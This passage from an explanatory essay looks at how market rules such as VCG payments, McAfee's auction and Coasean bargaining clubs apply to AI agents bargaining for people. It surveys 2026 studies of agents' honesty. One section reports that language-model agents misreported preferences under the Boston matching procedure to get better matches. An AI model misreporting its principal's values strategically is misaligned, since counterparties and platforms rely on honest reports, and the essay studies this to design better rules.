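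Tastes are harder to separate from the conversation, because the delegate needs them to ask sensible questions. The principal can still give requirements instead of personal details. A delegate can look for comfortable headphones with strong noise cancellation without knowing that the buyer is a consultant who flies every week. It is uncertain whether this would reduce leakage much, since the requirements may also hint at what the buyer would pay. But personal details clearly carry a lot of information. In the headphone experiment, descriptions of people's jobs, homes and habits produced a slope of 0.85 without mentioning money.

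## Market rules that keep delegates' reports honest

A delegate can lose a deal by hiding its principal's limit, or lose the surplus by revealing it. Market rules can ease both problems by giving people less reason to hide their limits. But when the buyer and the owner both have private limits, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that any such rule must prevent some worthwhile trades, use outside money or make some people take part at a loss.

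### An intermediary that shades for both sides

The *revelation principle* is that an intermediary can reproduce the result of any bargaining procedure by collecting honest reports and doing the bargaining for everyone. Lying to the intermediary doesn't help, because the intermediary would then bargain less well for the liar.

In Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price auction, for example, buyers and owners with limits anywhere from $0 to $100 shade their offers by a known formula. An intermediary could replace the auction with a simpler rule: trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the owner's, at a price of $16.67 plus a third of the sum of the two limits. Under this rule, each side does best to report its true limit if the other side does too. A buyer with an $80 limit and an owner with a $40 limit would trade at $56.67, the same price they would have reached by shading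 in the auction.

The bicycle worth $60 to the buyer and $40 to the owner still doesn't sell. The intermediary can see the $20 of surplus but has to refuse the trade. If it let such pairs trade, people would come to expect this and start shading their reports again. A trusted intermediary therefore has to keep the limits secret and also stick to its rule even when that looks wasteful.

Honesty isn't the only stable outcome under this rule. If every owner reports $100 and every buyer reports $0, nothing sells, and no one person can change that by reporting honestly. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) calls the revelation principle "a principle of optimism", because it holds in every setting only if the designer assumes that people will settle on the designer's preferred equilibrium. Whitmeyer also proves that adding payments can largely fix this problem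 when values are private and independent. The payments average zero for anyone facing honest participants but make every dishonest equilibrium unstable. They may have to be very large, which would be impractical when the item for sale is a $60 bicycle.

Without an intermediary, fewer results are possible. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) consider an organisation that must deal through a representative and can only restrict which menus of deals the representative offers. The choice of menu can reveal what the representative knows, so the other side must still find honesty worthwhile after learning that information. This stricter condition matters when two partners jointly own an asset. An intermediary can get it to the partner who values it more if their shares are similar enough. If one partner makes the offers to the other, no restriction on the menus can guarantee that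 outcome, whatever the shares.

### What each trading rule costs

A platform can make honesty a dominant strategy by fixing the price before anyone reports. Suppose it sets the price at $50 and asks each side for a yes or a no. If limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100, both sides say yes a quarter of the time. When they do, the buyer's limit averages $75 and the owner's $25, so the average surplus is $50 per trade, or $12.50 across all pairs. That is 75% of the roughly $16.67 per pair that would be possible if every mutually beneficial trade took place.

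The $60 buyer and the $40 owner trade at $50, but a buyer with a $90 limit and an owner with a $55 limit don't. The platform also has to choose the price well. At $30 the average surplus falls to $10.50, and the platform can't use the reports to correct the price without giving people a reason to shade them.

If the owner names the price instead, the average surplus is also $12.50, but the owner gets $8.33 of it and the buyer $4.17.

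*Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payments extend the second-price auction to many kinds of joint decision. Each participant pays for any loss their presence causes the others and is paid for any gain. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and every worthwhile trade happens. But the bicycle's buyer pays only $40 while its owner receives $60, so somebody has to supply the other $20.

| Rule | When honesty is best | Average surplus | Outside money needed, on average |
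|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary with a $25 margin | If the other side is honest | $14.06 (84%) | none |
| Price fixed at $50 | Always | $12.50 (75%) | none |
| Owner names the price | Always for the buyer, never for most owners | $12.50 (75%) | none |
| VCG payments | Always | $16.67 (100%) | $16.67 |

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, suggests giving up honesty to keep every worthwhile trade, another option, and gives "posted-price bargaining" as the example. This is impossible because, by the revelation principle, an intermediary could then achieve the same result with honest reports, which Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem forbids.

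### More buyers and more owners

Better rules are possible when several people want to trade the same thing, because a rule can then base the price on other people's reports. The economist Preston McAfee proposed a rule of this kind in 1992. Suppose three buyers would pay $60, $52 and $45 for a bicycle, and three owners of identical bicycles would accept $30, $40 and $70. Two trades are worthwhile, the $60 buyer with the $30 owner and the $52 buyer with the $40 owner, for a total surplus of $42.

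McAfee's auctioneer first tries the price halfway between the limits of the best excluded buyer and the best excluded owner, here $45 and $70. The result, $57.50, is more than the $52 buyer will pay, so the auctioneer cancels the least valuable trade and uses that pair's limits as the prices. The $60 buyer pays $52, the $30 owner receives $40, and the auctioneer keeps the $12 difference. The total surplus falls to $30. If the last owner would accept $50 instead of $70, the halfway price is $47.50, both pairs trade and no surplus is lost.

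The $52 buyer could restore the cancelled trade by bidding $58, but would then have to pay $57.50. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone, and the rule cancels at most one worthwhile trade. Losing one of only two worthwhile trades is serious, but the loss is trivial in a market with a thousand. The rule doesn't help a lone buyer and owner, because there is nobody else to set the price.

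Even under ordinary auction rules, people have less reason to misreport their limits in a large market. If 100 buyers and 100 sellers have limits spread evenly from $0 to $100, neighbouring limits are about 50 cents apart. A buyer whose bid sets the price can lower it by only about 50 cents before someone else's report sets it instead, and risks losing the purchase by trying. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams proved in 1994 that with *m* traders on each side, misreporting shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m* and the share of surplus lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*². Doubling the number of traders therefore cuts the upper bound on that share to about a quarter.

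Aldridge also describes experiments in which the trading rules accounted for most of the market's efficiency. In 1962 Vernon Smith found that people in a *continuous double auction*, where anyone can make or accept an offer at any time, soon captured nearly all the surplus, although they didn't know each other's limits. In 1993 Gode and Sunder replaced the people with programs that bid at random but never at a loss, and the programs did almost as well. Some of the language models in Erdogan and colleagues' auction did much worse, but they could submit only one price each, while Gode and Sunder's programs could keep trying.

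Used bicycles differ too much from one another to form a market with hundreds of traders. A platform can gather more traders by collecting reports for a day and clearing them together, but waiting has drawbacks. Aldridge reports that share prices became more efficient for small and medium-sized companies when Taiwan's stock exchange switched from clearing trades in frequent batches to continuous trading in 2020.

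### Whether delegates could bargain over noise and fumes

Some people expect delegates to extend bargaining well beyond shopping. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining cost nothing. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could bring that cost close to zero. A delivery truck's agent might pay a household with an asthmatic child for driving diesel down its street, or choose another route if the price is too high. The argument depends on several premises:

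1. Many nuisances and shared goods have no price because finding the people affected and agreeing terms costs more than the deal is worth.
2. Delegates will make finding people, negotiating and enforcing deals very cheap.
3. Delegates will know what each person would pay or accept.
4. People and their delegates will report those amounts honestly.
5. The law will settle who starts with which right, and courts will enforce the deals.
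6. Therefore people will be able to bargain over far more than they do now.

The first two premises are plausible. The third is doubtful on present evidence, since digital twins do little better than a model that knows nothing about the person. But in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild replies that people's understanding of their own preferences is often vague and changing, and thinks researchers should compare agents with the humans they replace rather than with an all-knowing ideal. This is a fair answer to complaints about accuracy, but it doesn't address the fourth premise, because a person who knows exactly how much noise bothers them may still exaggerate.

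Suppose a bar would pay up to $120 to hold a late concert, and its three neighbours have a right to quiet. Maya would accept $10 to allow the concert, Noor $20 and Tom $60. The total harm is $90, which leaves a surplus of $30. If each neighbour receives what they ask for, Tom can ask for $90 and take the whole surplus. If all three add $15 to their true figures, the total is $135 and the bar cancels the concert.

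Krier proposes a bargaining club to discourage neighbours from exaggerating the least they would accept. Each neighbour enters that figure privately, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Exaggerating risks losing the deal, and because everyone is paid at a common price, entering a higher figure doesn't bring a larger payment.

The common price is hard to choose. If the neighbours split the bar's $120 equally, each gets $40. Tom, who needs $60, would then lose $20 by reporting honestly, so he does better to report $100, which blocks the deal. If the price has to satisfy every neighbour, each must receive $60, and the bar won't pay $180. Tom's figure would also set the price for everyone, so he would again have a reason to exaggerate. The club works as described only when the neighbours suffer about equally.

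Krier's other safeguard is a charge modelled on the *Harberger tax*, under which people pay a percentage of whatever value they claim. Suppose Tom is the only neighbour, the noise would cost him $40, and the most the bar would pay is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Without a tax, Tom does best to claim $70. If *c* is the true harm and *t* the tax rate, then

best claim = *c*/2 + $50 × (1 − *t*)

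A tax of 20% lowers Tom's best claim to $60, and a tax of 60% lowers it to the honest $40. But at 60%, a neighbour who would suffer $60 of harm does best to claim only $50, and one who would suffer $20 does best to claim $30, so no single rate makes everyone honest. The tax also falls most heavily on the people whom the nuisance hurts most, such as the family with the asthmatic child. Krier would apply it only to "chronic hyper-bidders", but a high claim alone doesn't show whether the person is exaggerating.

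*The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) describes a system in which each participant's payment depends on how far its actions are from the market average and on outcomes that everyone can observe, so people don't have to disclose their private information. For noise, that could mean charging bars that are louder than average and paying quieter ones. The approach needs something measurable, so it suits noise better than the ugliness of a building.

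### Shared goods and large groups

People have a reason to understate what they would pay for a shared good. Suppose a garden would cost $90 and is worth $55 to Maya, $40 to Noor and $15 to Tom. It is worth building because those values total $110. If each person pays what they report, and Noor and Tom report truthfully, Maya can report $35 and the garden will still be built. But if Noor and Tom follow the same reasoning, the reports will total less than $90 and the garden won't be built.

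VCG payments make honest reporting each person's best choice here too. Each person starts with an equal share of $30. At that price, the garden would leave Noor $10 better off and Tom $15 worse off, a combined loss of $5, so the group wouldn't build it without Maya. Her report changes the decision, so she pays that $5 on top of her share. This time the payments bring in $5 too much instead of too little, and the group can't simply return it without affecting what people report. Tom also has to pay $30 for something worth $15 to him, so he wouldn't join voluntarily.

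More participants make honesty easier in a bicycle market but harder with shared goods. In a city of a million people, one person's report almost never decides whether a park goes ahead, so a resident who understates its value saves money and still gets to use it. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of a group voluntarily agreeing to fund such a good falls towards zero as the group grows. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition in a nanosecond, which would solve the problem of finding each other but wouldn't remove the incentive to understate.

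*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that automate too many jobs and so reduce demand for one another's products. Even if an AI agent bargains for each worker, a deal between one firm and its own workers doesn't account for the harm to other firms. Coase accepted that private bargaining fails when many parties are involved.

The starting rights can also change the outcome. Suppose Tom would need $60 to put up with the concert but would pay only $30 to stop it, and the concert is worth $45 to the bar. If Tom has a right to quiet, the bar won't pay the $60 he needs, so there is no concert. If the bar has a right to make noise, Tom won't pay the $45 it would need to cancel, so the concert goes ahead. Krier acknowledges that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay for it, and leaves the choice of starting rights to existing law and democratic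 politics.

In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, a reader objects that contracts for everything would favour people with better agents. Project Deal partly supports this worry, since the stronger model got better prices and people didn't notice. Krier suggests that governments could pay for a basic agent for everyone, but a basic agent would still have to bargain against better ones.

Despite these problems, bargaining through delegates can still be better than a blanket ban. If it succeeded only half the time, it would save, on average, half of the $30 surplus that a ban on late concerts always loses. It is most promising for disputes among a few people whose rights are clear, such as roommates and next-door neighbours, which is also where Krier expects people to start using it.

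Shahidi and colleagues argue, more modestly, that agents could make it practical to use matching procedures that already reward honesty. Few markets use these procedures because participants would have to rank hundreds of options, but an agent could produce the ranking from a description of its principal's tastes. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* cites a finding that central matching works well when preferences are easy to describe but breaks down otherwise, and suggests that language models could help with the harder cases. Easier elicitation is much more useful here than for noise, because participants already had a reason to be honest and the obstacle was getting the information.

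### Whether language models report honestly when they should

These guarantees assume that participants recognise their best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents on one side of a market, such as students, each had to find a partner among five on the other, such as schools. The study compared free negotiation with five matching procedures, in three settings and with five sets of preferences, and ran every combination 100 times. All the agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes strategic lying as easy as possible.

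The best-known procedure is *deferred acceptance*. Students apply to schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere, so students have nothing to gain by hiding their true first choice.

| Procedure | Is honesty always best? | Honest language-model agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
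|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | yes | 99% to 100% | 40% to 60% |

In the first two rows, the models and people had the same preferences and nearly the same instructions, so these rows are fairly good evidence that the models understood deferred acceptance better than people did. Hoshino and colleagues include the last row only for reference because the instructions differed.

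The matching procedures also generally did better than free negotiation. A match is *stable* if no student and school would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches at least 86% of the time in every setting, while negotiation between randomly paired agents did so at most 60% of the time. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better and sometimes reached 100%, but only with some sets of preferences.

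The models often misreported under the "Boston" procedure, where schools accept applicants immediately and a student can gain by not listing a popular school first, so their honesty elsewhere wasn't simply habit. Many of those that misreported got a better match. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that agents may need stricter guarantees than people do, because they are better at finding ways to gain by lying.

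But Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time in *top trading cycles*, where students in effect swap their priorities at different schools, even though honesty is a dominant strategy there too. The agents also sometimes named a procedure and its best strategy when their instructions mentioned neither. Some of their honesty may therefore come from having read about famous procedures, and may not carry over to a new rule that a shopping platform invents.

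Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed second-price auction among three agents that valued an item at $40, $65 and $90. They ran it 30 times with each of two Llama models, both far behind the best current ones. The agent that valued the item at $90 won every time. With Llama 4 Scout it bid exactly $90 in all 30 auctions, but with Llama 3.1 8B it bid $90 only once, and its bids ranged from $75 to $100.

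None of those inaccurate bids cost anything, though a bid of $75 would have lost to a rival's $80. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who checked only whether the right agent won would have missed the difference between the models. A company that replaces the model behind its delegates could therefore change how honestly they bid and not notice.

The way a platform presents its rules can make delegates' reports more honest. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older models bid for items worth up to $49 to them. In sealed second-price auctions, the models bid $0.50 to $5.30 too low on average, whereas people usually bid too high. When the price rose on a clock and the models only had to stay in or leave, the average error fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. In a school-matching task, a short explanation of why honesty was safe cut the errors in the models'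 rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking the models to think about their opponents made results worse. More capable models were already close to honest, so these changes matter most for cheap models.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) objects more fundamentally that VCG payments can't guarantee honesty from language models, because a model's valuation depends on its prompt. It claims that for any payment scheme, some choice of prompts makes a false report better than the true one. But this requires judging the result by a different valuation from the one the agent reported as true. If the $60 valuation is the principal's, a delegate that values the bicycle at $45 after a change of wording is mistaken, and VCG payments still reward it for reporting $60. The objection gives little reason to abandon VCG, though it is a good reason to keep the principal's figure outside the prompt.

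All these experiments gave the agents their preferences or values, so they test whether a delegate reports a known value honestly, not whether that value was right.

### Checking the rules and limiting reuse

Participants also must trust that the platform follows its own rules. Albayaydh and Zhao propose that each bidder first submit a *commitment*, a coded fingerprint of its bid, and reveal the bid only after the auction closes. Anyone can then check that the bid matches the fingerprint, so nobody can change a bid after seeing the others.

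A program between the agents also rejects messages that break the rules and logs everything. In a bargaining task, this program made results more consistent but hardly changed the average share of the possible gain, which went from 76% to 78% with one model and from 84% to 83% with the other. The program can't detect manipulation that stays within the permitted message format.

Cryptographic proofs and audits cannot establish that a reported limit is true. Krier mentions *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's delegate could use one to prove that its recorded limit covers the owner's price, but not that the limit is the most the buyer would pay. An auditor can confirm that a platform applied its pricing rule and kept the reports sealed, but whether the reports are honest still depends on people's incentives.

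Those incentives disappear if the platform reuses the reports. Suppose a buyer honestly reports a $60 limit to a platform that has fixed today's price at $50. Next month, the platform charges each customer $1 less than their reported limit, so this buyer pays $59. Had the buyer reported $51, they would still have bought the item today and would pay only $50 next month. The rule therefore rewards honesty only if the platform is also banned from using the reports to set later prices.

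Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents may keep data beyond its intended use, or infer sensitive facts that others can use against people. For instance, an employer could offer a lower salary to someone who seems to be pregnant. They expect that lawmakers will need to adapt privacy laws, but add that very strict rules could stop agents from learning what their principals want. They also suggest that both sides could commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question. A job applicant's agent could then ask about maternity leave without revealing anything, because every applicant's agent would ask. Shopping delegates could do the same with questions about discounts and cheaper models.

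Large platforms are the obvious candidates to run such markets, but they often have their own interest in what buyers will pay. Rothschild notes that closed platforms reduce risk by controlling who takes part, but expects them to keep a disproportionate share of the gains if they can stop agents from dealing elsewhere. A buyer who doesn't trust the platform has a reason to prefer the fixed price, even though it loses a quarter of the possible surplus, because accepting $50 reveals much less than reporting the exact $60, as the intermediary and VCG payments both require.
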